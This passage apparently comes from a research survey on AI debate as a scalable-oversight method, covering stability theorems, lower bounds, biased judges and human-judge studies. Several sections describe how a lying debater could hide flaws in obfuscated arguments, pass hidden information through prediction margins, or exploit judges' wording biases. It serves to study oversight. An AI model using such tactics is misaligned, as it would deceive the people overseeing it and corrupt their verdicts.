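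Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling fragile arguments separately. If most of them turn out to be mathematical, debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for these and reserve prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would not help with the honest physics arguments of 2020, which were fragile but written in ordinary language.

### What both debaters have to know

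The soundness theorem also assumes that Bob can do whatever Alice can. In the proof, he may use her abilities at every step of his calculation. A commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving answered that the protocol is meant for debaters that share heuristics because they are copies of one model or very similar models. He said the paper didn't use the word "heuristic" because theorists had taken this assumption for granted for so long.

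Even if Alice and Bob are the same model, Bob may miss something Alice is hiding if she has seen information that he has not. For example, if she deliberately puts a bug in a program, a copy of her that starts with only the finished code may not find it. Irving's solution is to let Bob see either Alice's reasoning or all the material she worked from. Irving thinks that if Bob is similar to Alice and has that access, he should not miss anything she is hiding. If Alice is much different from Bob or stronger than him, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

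## The limit on protocols that only query human judgment

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to estimate how likely Alice's subclaims are to be true, so a much stronger Alice may be able to exploit him. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob only checks how Alice's argument fits together, without estimating anything, and his guarantee holds however strong she is. They also proved that no protocol of this kind can manage with much less work if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and getting answers. Brown-Cohen is one of the paper's four authors. The other three had found and fixed the error in the theorem about prover-estimator debate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

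### A protocol that rejects fragile arguments

The running example is an AI, Alice, that has carried out a social science project. Her analysis relies on a statistical assumption, and everyone has agreed on a rule for settling whether it is justified: it is if most of the published studies in the field are correct and support it. Each study then gives one subclaim. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question.
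2. She splits it into q subclaims and answers yes or no to each. If her answers, combined by the agreed rule, don't give the answer she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the verdict is to mistakes in her answers. If the result is above a limit ρ, set in advance, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to that subclaim by splitting it in turn.
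5. After d rounds, a person answers the subclaim that remains. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Suppose there are 99 studies and Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, support the assumption. If she is wrong about the assumption, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 yes answers are false. Without knowing anything about the studies, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than one in four, of picking a false answer.

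Now suppose she says that only 50 of the 99 support it. A single false answer would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it is one in 50. To be sure, he would have to check all 50, so sampling doesn't reduce his work. The same is true of a proof whose 99 steps must all hold, where his chance is one in 99. With a limit of 4, Alice loses both debates at step 3, even if everything she has said is true.

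### Fractional block sensitivity

Bob's calculation has to work for any rule, including rules that weight some subclaims more than others. Li and colleagues use a measure from query complexity, the study of how many times a computation must query its input.

Take Alice's answers and the agreed rule. A block is any set of her answers, and it is sensitive if reversing every answer in it would change the verdict. In the first example, any 17 of the 66 yes answers form a sensitive block. One way to measure fragility is to count how many sensitive blocks fit side by side without sharing an answer. Here the count is three, since three blocks use 51 answers and a fourth would need 68. The fractional version lets blocks overlap, but gives each a weight and limits how much weight can fall on any one answer. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that fits:

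maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B

subject to w_B ≥ 0 for every B, and, for every answer i, Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i

For 66 yes answers out of 99, the maximum is 66/17, or about 3.9. It approaches 4 as the number of studies grows, and Li and colleagues use 4. A high value means there are many largely separate ways to overturn the verdict, and a lie could be hidden in any of them.

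Fractional block sensitivity is the same measure as stability in prover-estimator debate. There, a lying Bob chooses how often to reverse each block of answers. He wants to flip the verdict as often as possible without reversing any single answer more than a fraction ε of the time. Dividing his probabilities by ε gives the weights w_B. A split is therefore ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ.

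This kind of optimisation problem, a linear program, has a twin called its dual, which has the same optimum. The dual puts a weight t on each answer instead of each block:

minimise Σ t_i over all answers i

subject to t_i ≥ 0 for every i, and, for every sensitive block B, Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the answers in B

Bob picks subclaim i with probability p_i = t_i / Σ t_j, where t_i is the subclaim's weight. In the first example, each yes answer has a weight of 1/17 and each no answer has a weight of zero. Any 17 yes answers therefore have a total weight of 1, and Bob is equally likely to pick any of the 66 yes answers. He ignores the no answers because a false one could not have helped Alice reach a majority.

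Bob's probabilities are uneven when some answers matter more. Suppose a claim holds only if A is true and at least two of B, C and D are true, and Alice says all four are true. Reversing A alone changes the verdict, and so does reversing any two of the others. The dual gives A a weight of 1 and the others ½ each, for a total of 2.5, so Bob picks A 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. If Alice's verdict is wrong, either A is false or at least two of the others are, so Bob has at least a 40% chance of picking a false answer.

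### Why Bob catches a lie

Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer and her split has passed both checks. Some of her answers to the subclaims must be false, since correct answers would have given the correct verdict. Her false answers form a sensitive block, because reversing only those would make the verdict correct. The dual's second condition guarantees that this block has weight at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

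If he does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, and the same argument applies to the next round. After d rounds, the chance that she has already lost, or is still defending a wrong answer when it reaches a person, is at least 1/ρ^d. An honest Alice wins every time if she can answer all her subclaims and her splits stay within the limit.

The table works this out for three rounds of debate with 99 subclaims in each split. The whole tree has 99³, or 970,299, leaves.

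| Alice's argument | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false answer in one round | Average number of debates to catch a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the subclaims hold, and a majority is enough | 4 | at least 1 in 4 | at most 64 |
| 50 of the 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 50 | at least 1 in 50 | at most 125,000 |
| All 99 have to hold | 99 | at least 1 in 99 | at most 970,299 |

In the first row, Alice has to answer only 297 subclaims per debate. But a lying Alice may still win 63 debates out of 64, so it takes 191 debates to have a 95% chance of catching her at least once. The number of debates needed grows quickly with depth. Ten rounds at a ρ of 4 would take about a million. That is far fewer than the 90 billion billion leaves of the full tree, but still a lot of work for one question.

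### What the new protocol improves

The October protocol's guarantee covers each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only that Alice will be right on most questions if training succeeds. The protocol shows that an average-case analysis is not necessary, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote as late as July 2026 that they believed it was.

Bob's strategy is also fixed in advance, whereas the earlier proof needed a Bob built specifically for each Alice. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, though the term is slightly loose for Bob, because if he knew where the flaw was, he would do better to go straight to it than to sample. Still, his one strategy has a guaranteed chance of success against every Alice. They expect this to make training more stable than the older protocol, in which one debater has to keep adapting to the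 other, but they have not tested it.

Large collections of evidence are also easier to handle. In prover-estimator debate, the bound on Bob's size included a factor of 2^(3q), which ruled out splitting a claim into 99 studies at once. The new Bob may also face a huge calculation if the rule is complicated, because 99 answers can form about 2^99 blocks, but he needs only one division when every study counts equally.

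The new protocol handles the same class of problems as the old one, so Barnes's objection still applies. Obfuscated arguments lose, but so do honest arguments that depend on every step being correct.

Both protocols' guarantees also cover only the verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) examine what else a debater can communicate while winning honestly, using the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice predicts how likely a person is to say yes. Bob can successfully object only if her prediction is off by more than a set margin, so she can adjust each prediction within that margin to pass on information unrelated to the question. Each prediction carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist over many rounds, which limits this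 tactic but doesn't make the transcript safe in general. Alice has a similar freedom in the October protocol, where she chooses how to split each claim.

### Why other protocols cannot do much better

A proof of 1,000 steps that all have to hold illustrates the lower bound. If a checker can ask people about only 100 of them, then however it chooses, there is some step it asks about at most 10% of the time. The checker should accept the proof if every step is true and reject it if only that step is false, but at least 90% of the time it gets the same answers in both cases and can't tell them apart.

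Li and colleagues prove the general version for trees. Suppose every split in a tree of depth d has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and a checker may ask at most m questions. Then some of the human answers can be changed so that the correct verdict reverses, but the checker's probability of accepting the claim changes by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that is right at least 90% of the time both before and after the change must therefore ask at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions. With three rounds (d = 3), the minimum is 52 questions when ρ is 4, and about 776,000 when every split has 99 subclaims that must all hold.

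We can find which answers to change by working down from the top of the tree. At the top level, some sensitive block of subclaims receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's questions. Within each of those subclaims, some sensitive block receives at most 1/ρ of the questions asked within that subclaim, and so on down to the leaves. The leaves selected this way receive at most 1/ρ^d of the checker's questions in total, but changing their answers can reverse the verdict.

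The checker in this theorem combines the judge with an honest Bob, sees the whole tree at once, can question Alice any number of times and has unlimited computing power. The number m counts both the questions that the judge puts to people and Bob's own predictions of what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict the theorem because, although people answer only one question in that protocol, Bob has to predict the answers for the whole tree to find that question.

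The theorem assumes that each leaf is a different question. If every step of a proof reduced to the same question, a single answer would settle them all. The theorem also takes the tree as given. Alice may know a less fragile argument for the same claim, in which case the limit for that claim depends on the better argument.

The proof's most important assumption is that human judgment is a black box, so any set of human answers can be reversed without changing the others. But people's answers are often connected. For example, a reviewer who rejects one study because of its statistical method will probably reject others that use the same method. With such connections, some of the worlds in the proof could never occur, and a checker that used the connections might need fewer questions.

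### How much of a debate the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, gives a much more encouraging figure for a different quantity, the number of bits of a debate the judge has to read.

Suppose Alice claims to know the output of a circuit. She writes down the value at every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) bits to learn which gate Bob named, and three more for that gate's value and its two inputs. The total is about 23 bits for a million gates and about 43 for a trillion.

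The judge can use the same method to avoid reading a long debate in full. Alice works through the calculation the judge would have made, Bob points to a mistake in it, and the judge checks only that point. This is why reading a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem in PSPACE, and for a slightly larger class in which the judge gets a short hint that depends only on the length of the question. Choosing what to read at random hardly helps, because if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time has to read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits.

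These results assume unlimited debaters, which the paper calls "all-powerful provers". Its open problems include what happens when the debaters are limited, and when the debate also involves questions about human values. In an obfuscated argument, the judge would still need only a few bits to check the flaw, but Bob has to find it first, and Li and colleagues' lower bound is on the work needed to find it.

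### Ways around the limit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had asked whether stability was necessary, and UK AISI had asked whether there was a better definition of it. The October result answers both questions for debates that split claims recursively and treat human judgment as a black box. In these debates, stability is necessary, and fractional block sensitivity is the right way to measure it. New rules could reduce the work by a modest factor at most, and could not make debate work for the honest but fragile arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano in 2020.

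The result supports the theorists' claim that a proof can make some experiments unnecessary, but it also means that protocol designers need to find something new to exploit, either in how people judge or in what the debaters can and cannot do.

For an ordinary computation, a weak verifier can check a powerful AI without an opposing AI. It does this by rewriting the computation as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so testing one random point will almost always expose a lie. The method fails when the computation relies on human judgment, because the random point doesn't correspond to any question a person could answer.

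Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find two cases where a single AI is enough. They wanted to do without an opponent because debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful. In the first case, the black box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point and asks the black box one question to check that the two polynomials match there. This works even if every answer has to be right, so it gets around the limit completely.

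However, the black box has to return values at points that lie between ordinary questions. Anyone with a copy of a database can calculate such values, but nobody has shown how to do this for human judgment. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards black boxes that a simple machine learning model could learn to predict. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the code behind human judgment, but they leave open that some weaker kind of structure might be enough.

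The second case needs no structure in the answers, but it does need a robust computation, one whose result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the answers is wrong. The AI writes down every question and answer and commits to the list with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it can't change any entry later. It then proves that these answers lead to the claimed result, and the verifier checks about 2/ε random entries. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, the verifier has at most about a 14% chance of missing them all. When ε is 1%, the verifier makes about 200 checks, however long the list is.

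In the example where two thirds of the subclaims hold at every level, overturning the result would take at least 17³, or 4,913, false leaves out of 970,299. The computation therefore tolerates errors in about 0.5% of its answers, and the verifier in this method needs about 400 checks. In debate, Bob needs only about 130 debates for similar confidence, because he ignores answers that could not have helped Alice. The single AI also has to write out the entire tree. Robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, so this method doesn't help fragile arguments either. The verifier also needs a description of the whole computation from the start, whereas in debate Alice can work out the argument as she goes. Nobody knows how to describe some tasks in this way, and Chen and colleagues list these tasks as an open problem.

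They suggest that people could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking a majority vote. This would reduce random slips, but not mistakes that most people share.

Another way around the limit is to have whoever answers a question sign the answer cryptographically. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that an AI can then give a short proof that it used only genuine answers. This works for any computation, fragile or not, and needs no opponent. The paper is mainly about checking results based on confidential data, such as medical records. When training AI systems, someone would have to give and sign every answer the computation uses, so a tree with 970,299 leaves would need 970,299 signed judgments. The method therefore saves time for the verifier but not for the people who answer. It is better suited to answers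 from a database or a laboratory instrument, provided the verifier trusts whoever holds the signing key.

Li and colleagues also suggest using the limits of real debaters. In the lower bound, Alice sends the same messages whether or not her argument has a flaw. A real Alice may be unable to do this under questioning, because an obfuscating debater, unlike an honest one, does not know the answers to her subclaims. The earlier idea of testing a copy of Alice on problems that Bob has already solved is meant to detect this difference, but it works only for some kinds of problem. Li and colleagues do not offer a more general method.

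## Whether real arguments and real judges fit the theorems

Given the lower bound that Li and colleagues proved, debate's usefulness depends on how many important questions have arguments that still hold despite a few mistakes. The theorems also assume that people answer the simple questions at the end of a debate correctly. No proof can establish either assumption, because one is about the arguments that exist for real claims and the other is about human psychology.

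### Buying stability with evidence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for an argument. People should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments, and scientists already check for this. Researchers who pool the results of many studies in a meta-analysis typically leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

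A long proof, or any other argument in which every part has to hold, would fail such a check. The 2025 version of the paper offered a way to make even these arguments stable. The method is based on work by John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by running several copies of each part and taking the majority output. In a debate, Alice would replace each question for a person with several questions about the same point, and the majority of the answers would decide that point.

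Suppose a true claim has ten steps that must all hold, and a lying Bob can lower his probability for each step by ten percentage points without losing much. He can then lower the probability of the main claim to 35%. If Alice instead has nine independent pieces of evidence for each step, and Bob can lower his probability for each piece by ten points, the majority of the pieces for each step is still right more than 99.9% of the time, and the probability of the main claim stays above 99%.

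The theorem requires a strong form of independence, in which each piece of evidence is very likely to give the right answer whatever the other pieces show. Alice also needs a lot of evidence, because the construction takes a new vote at every level of the argument and uses fresh evidence each time. With nine-way votes at three levels, she needs 9³, or 729, independent pieces of evidence for each original question, and few claims in any science have that many.

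The construction also relied on the paper's original definition of stability, which limited Bob to a small error on each piece of evidence regardless of the others. Under the corrected definition, he can lie about several pieces at once. In the example, he can pick one of the ten steps at random and say that five of its nine pieces of evidence are false. Each piece comes out false in only one draw in 18, but the main claim comes out false in every draw. Without the votes, each step would have to come out false in one draw in ten. The votes therefore raise ρ from 10 to 18, which makes the argument less stable.

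Independent evidence still helps when a majority of it is enough to establish the claim itself. If nine pieces of evidence support a claim and five would be enough, ρ is only 1.8. But if a claim needs ten things to be true, more evidence for each of them doesn't reduce that number. Barnes's objection that the protocol excludes proofs and other arguments where errors add up therefore still holds, despite the theorem that seemed to offer a way around it.

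UK AISI expects most practical arguments to contain at least one fragile point. It hopes that accidental mistakes at such points do less damage than deliberate ones. If so, a debater who only avoids deliberate mistakes might succeed with a less stable argument. Nobody has yet turned this intuition into a theorem.

### Telling whether evidence is independent

Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can accurately say if they are independent. The judge needs to know where the evidence came from, because independence is about how the pieces would vary together, and checking whether each piece is true gives only one set of answers.

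For example, suppose nine studies support a claim and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 30,000 cases. If all nine use the same dataset and can be wrong only if it is corrupt, the majority is wrong once in 20 cases, and 90 more studies of the same data would not help.

UK AISI worries that an AI could make people overconfident by presenting many pieces of evidence that look separate but share a source. It suggests that the right test of independence may differ between experimental results and abstract arguments in philosophy or mathematics. It also asks whether debates could settle questions about independence, which would help only if those questions had stable arguments too.

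Evidence from AI systems may be especially hard to combine. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that AI agents often share weights, training data and training methods, so their mistakes may be more alike than those of separate people. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence, even though two of them, Irving and Pfau, have worked on debate for years.

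### Barnes's two hopes

The theorems require a stable argument for enough of the questions that matter, not for every question. In 2025, Barnes hoped that obfuscated arguments would rarely cause trouble in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters usually have a compact, stable argument.

An exercise that Barnes suggested earlier could provide some evidence on the first possibility. A debater would try to construct an obfuscated argument about primality testing, and researchers would look for what makes this difficult. If obfuscation turned out to be possible only on certain recognisable topics, debate would be safe to use on the others even without a protocol that works everywhere.

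For the second possibility, Barnes mentioned a counterexample from Christiano about translation. A model might learn a language from a huge amount of text, with no dictionary or translated examples. It could be right about what a sentence means even if its only reason is that this meaning fits everything else it has read. That reason isn't compact, and it is hard to divide into claims that a person can check. Nobody has counted how often such cases occur.

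Her other hope was for a protocol that can detect when debaters have a quick way to find errors. Mathematicians have one when they check the proof of a primality test, but not when they look for a factor of RSA-2048. Such a protocol could accept some long, fragile but honest arguments that current protocols reject. It still would not cover all of a model's knowledge, since some of that knowledge may not be supported by any argument that people can understand.

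The lower bound leaves room for such a protocol, but nobody knows how to build one for arguments in general.

### Datasets that could test these hopes

Pfau gave high priority to finding out how often honest debaters have stable arguments. He thought experience with current models already gave good reason to expect that training on checkable tasks would carry over usefully to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next. On this view, debate is worth using only if it makes that carry-over more reliable without adding too much burden, and the burden depends on how stable the arguments are.

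His proposed "proof advice" dataset, about whether a hidden textbook proof uses a certain theorem, could help measure this. Researchers could borrow a method from meta-analysis and remove one consideration at a time from the honest debater's case. If the judge's verdict usually stays the same, stable arguments exist even for questions of taste. The dataset would be less useful for studying obfuscation, because the dishonest debater can offer a proof with no flaw to hide.

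To study obfuscation directly, researchers would need the dataset of obfuscated arguments that UK AISI has requested. Neither dataset appears to have been published by December 2026, so Barnes's first hope is about as untested as it was when she and Christiano described the problem in 2020.

### Theorems that hold for any judge

The theory of debate treats human judgment as a black box, which determines how much we can learn from it about human error. Irving argued in a co-written June 2025 post that a result about oversight is relevant only if it "relativises", meaning that it still holds when all parties can consult the same black box, whatever its answers.

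Many famous results fail this test. One shows that a single powerful AI can prove the answer to any problem in PSPACE to a weak verifier. Another shows that two AIs can do the same for any problem in NEXP, even if they are secretly on the same side, as long as they cannot communicate. With a black box, the two AIs have to compete, and each has to be open to cross-examination.

Real arguments and real judges fit the 2018 debate theorem because its proof depends only on the debaters taking turns, which they do whoever the judge is.

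The post presents relativisation as a rule of thumb that may have useful exceptions. Chen and colleagues later found one for black boxes whose answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. The post also warns that passing the test is not enough, because obfuscated arguments depend on the limits of an AI's intuition, and a black box can represent only the limits of human intuition.

A theorem that relativises holds for every black-box judge, including one that is wrong about medicine or believes whatever it hears last. It guarantees that debate will reach, with less work, the conclusion a full examination with that judge would have reached. If the judge's errors would have corrupted the full examination, even a perfect protocol will reproduce the corrupted result.

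### How a biased judge can trap the honest side

In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people always rate positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding claims as improbable. In prover-estimator debate, Alice writes the subclaims, so she controls how they sound. Bob could try to predict the person's ratings instead of what is true, but a biased person's ratings can contradict each other, and the protocol penalises Bob for contradicting himself.

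Suppose the dispute is about the survival rate for an operation. "Nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients dies" mean the same thing, but the human judge says yes to the first and no to the second. The debate has one round of splitting, and the stakes are set for a ρ of 2, so they are ½ in that round and 1 when the judge answers.

If Bob gives the claim a low probability, Alice says "too low" and restates the claim in the positive wording. Bob expects the person to say yes to that wording. If he raises his estimate to match, Alice earns half of the increase. If he keeps it low, she earns the whole difference when the person says yes. If he starts with a high probability, she says "too high" and uses the negative wording, with the same effect in reverse.

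Bob does best to start at 50% and then switch to whatever the person will say. Alice still earns 0.25 from the trap, plus an average of 0.125 from the opening draw. She earns the same amount whether her original answer was right or wrong, so training on such debates does not teach her to answer correctly. The newer protocol from Li and colleagues has a similar weakness, because there too Alice writes the subclaims and a person makes the final judgment.

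Irving agreed with Steiner that systematic bias is a serious problem, and added that it can make even the full examination unsafe, regardless of whether debate reproduces that examination. One precaution is to avoid using debate on the topics where people are most biased. Buhl and colleagues limited their safety case to AI research questions that involve no value judgments, partly because they expected less systematic bias there. Irving's worry that people are too optimistic about new safety schemes suggests this precaution may not be enough.

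### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

A protocol might also tolerate some bias. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. If people know where their errors are, they can deal with them in other ways.

He then gives Bob the power to reject some human answers:

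1. After seeing the main question, Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions as unreliable.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions.
3. If a marked question comes up in the debate, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice's case relies on a human bias, Bob can mark the questions where the bias appears. An honest Alice can win only if her argument still works no matter which set of answers Bob changes within the rule. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, she wins exactly when such an argument exists. Protecting against bias therefore has the same drawback as protecting against obfuscation, which is that correct arguments lose if they are fragile.

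Bob cannot write his rule down because it has to cover every question anyone might ask. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The debaters can ask Cliff whether he rejects a given question, and he returns to his saved state after each answer, so he cannot adapt his rule to the debate. Checking a random sample of questions shows whether he rejects too many.

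Cliff would have to work out a good rule in advance, which could be very hard. Irving would have preferred to build up the rule as the debate narrows, but he did not see how, since different branches may depend on the same human answers. He was also unsure how much of the guarantee would remain if the debaters had limited computing power, because Bob could then mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. UK AISI lists a related open problem, which is whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit human bias.

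### Which questions count

A limit on the fraction of wrong answers means little unless we specify which questions it covers. Suppose people answer 1% of the questions they normally encounter incorrectly. Trained debaters may steer towards strange questions, nearly all of them from that 1%. People could then be wrong in most debates even though the assumption is true.

Researchers could instead measure judges' errors on the questions that debates produce. Irving notes that researchers can collect these questions by watching trained debaters, but human accuracy on them remains an assumption until someone tests it. Ordinary accuracy figures are probably too high. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when training rewards an AI for passing human review, the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

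In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. Irving suggested having larger and more expert teams spend more time on some of the questions, then comparing their answers with the ordinary ones. He also suggested that developers could raise ε until debate stops making progress on the task they care about, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε to roughly the highest value at which debate still makes progress, which may be lower than safety requires.

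Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's new power to change answers. If there are ten million questions and ε is 0.1%, Bob can change 10,000 answers. A debate on a specialised subject may depend on only 1,000 answers, so he could change all of them and defeat any honest argument. A small ε protects an honest Alice only if her available evidence is spread over a large share of the questions.

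Another commenter thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed or lack expertise, and these mistakes may be largely random, but manipulation can push mistakes in a chosen direction. An error rate measured with rested judges and neutral questions could therefore be far too low when one debater is a skilled liar.

### How to measure the two assumptions

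To find out how common stable arguments are, researchers could sample questions that people would want an advanced AI to answer but whose answers are already known. Experts would write the best honest argument they could for each answer, level by level, and state how the subclaims combine. Researchers could then calculate ρ for every split and multiply the values along the argument. An argument with splits of 2, 3 and 4 needs at most about 24 debates, on average, to catch a lie under Li and colleagues' protocol. One with three levels of ten subclaims that must all hold needs up to 1,000. The share of questions that fall within a practical limit on the number of debates would be a direct estimate of how often debate is useful.

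A second experiment could test Barnes's hopes by paying skilled people to build obfuscated arguments, then giving both these and honest arguments of similar length to opponents, who could be other experts or AI models. At each branch, the opponents would say which part looks most suspicious. If they choose the faulty part no more often than chance, the obfuscation has worked. If they nearly always choose it, they have the kind of shortcut that Barnes hoped a protocol could recognise. The experiment would also provide the success rate that she and Christiano never measured.

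Testing the assumption about judges requires questions from the last round of debates between trained debaters, with reliable answers from a slower and more expensive process. Several people should answer each question separately, because how often their errors coincide matters as much as their accuracy. If two judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. If both are wrong on 8%, they share most of their errors, and adding more judges will not improve accuracy much.

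Researchers should also test judges on the same fact in different wordings. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal for studying debate, recommends signal detection theory, which measures a judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones separately from the judge's general readiness to say yes. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones when they are worded positively, but 50% of true claims and 10% of false ones when they are worded negatively. If half of the claims are true, the judge's accuracy is 70% with either wording, but a dishonest debater can make a false claim five times as likely to be accepted by wording it positively.

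Good results with today's models may not last. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods appeared to succeed. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the measurements with each stronger generation of debaters, using the questions those debaters choose to put to people.

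## What studies with human judges have found

Nobody appears to have measured how well people judge the questions that trained debaters choose to put to them. The published studies measure something easier, whether people pick the right answer more often after a debate than after some other kind of help. Since the physics trials of 2019 and 2020, most studies have used short stories. Those from 2022 found no benefit from debate, while those from 2023 and 2024 found a gain of about ten percentage points. Studies from 2025 and 2026 used claims about health and technology, as well as detective puzzles, and had more mixed results.

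### Arguments about a story the judge can skim

Sam Bowman's group at NYU began with QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked the answer they had argued for, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

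The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any excerpts or arguments that came with it. Their accuracy, which varied a little with how the team had chosen the wrong answer, was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with the story and the excerpts, and 68–72% when they also saw the arguments. The excerpts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the released data has 1,472 questions, with three workers per question in each condition. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

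Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because neither writer had replied to the other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals by ten writers. It also selected the 16 most accurate of 32 judges in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each verdict. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the pay scheme rewarded judges for abstaining when they were less than 75% sure, they gave wrong answers about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

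Parrish and colleagues then reread a sample of the arguments and noticed two kinds of question. Some had one plainly true answer and one plainly false one, and the honest writer could point to facts. Others asked about things like the mood of a story, where both answers were defensible to some extent. They suspected that the second kind made reading tests a hard setting for debate.

### Hiding the story from the judge

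In the group's next study, the debaters could read the story but the judge no longer could. Researchers call this design information asymmetry, and it makes the debaters experts compared with the judge. Fiction suits the design because the judge can't have learned the answer elsewhere. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people to debate and judge, 12 of them undergraduates on NYU's debate team. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that judges could trust them. After every round the judge had to give a probability for each answer and decide whether to continue, and could also ask questions.

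A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who asked for two more rounds and finished 90% sure of the right answer scored about −0.25, while one who stopped at once and stayed at 50% scored −1. Like the scoring rule in the physics trials, this one rewards honest probabilities. The penalty for extra rounds encourages judges to stop when another round would teach them little.

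The baseline was consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer unopposed. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time and could write twice as much per round as a debater. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that even someone who had read the story would agree with the official answer only about 92.5% of the time, so the judges in debates came fairly close to that ceiling. But they were overconfident, since they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

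The next large study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), replaced the human debaters with AI models. It used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, on the same kind of stories. For every turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument and submitted the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds and at most 900 words. The team selected 21 human judges from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, across debates and consultancies.

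| Help available to the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The 60% accuracy for human judges without help comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point gain is only approximate. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the same 47 questions. When Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of up to six judges per debate, weighting each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose to 95–98%, the highest in any of these studies.

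### Why the story studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from hiding the story from the judges. The 2022 judges could get 70% or more of the answers right by skimming it, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy. Judges who cannot see the story start with a 50% chance of being right, so almost any true information helps them. Michael and colleagues also suspected that the earlier judges had paid little attention to the arguments because they could look at the story instead.

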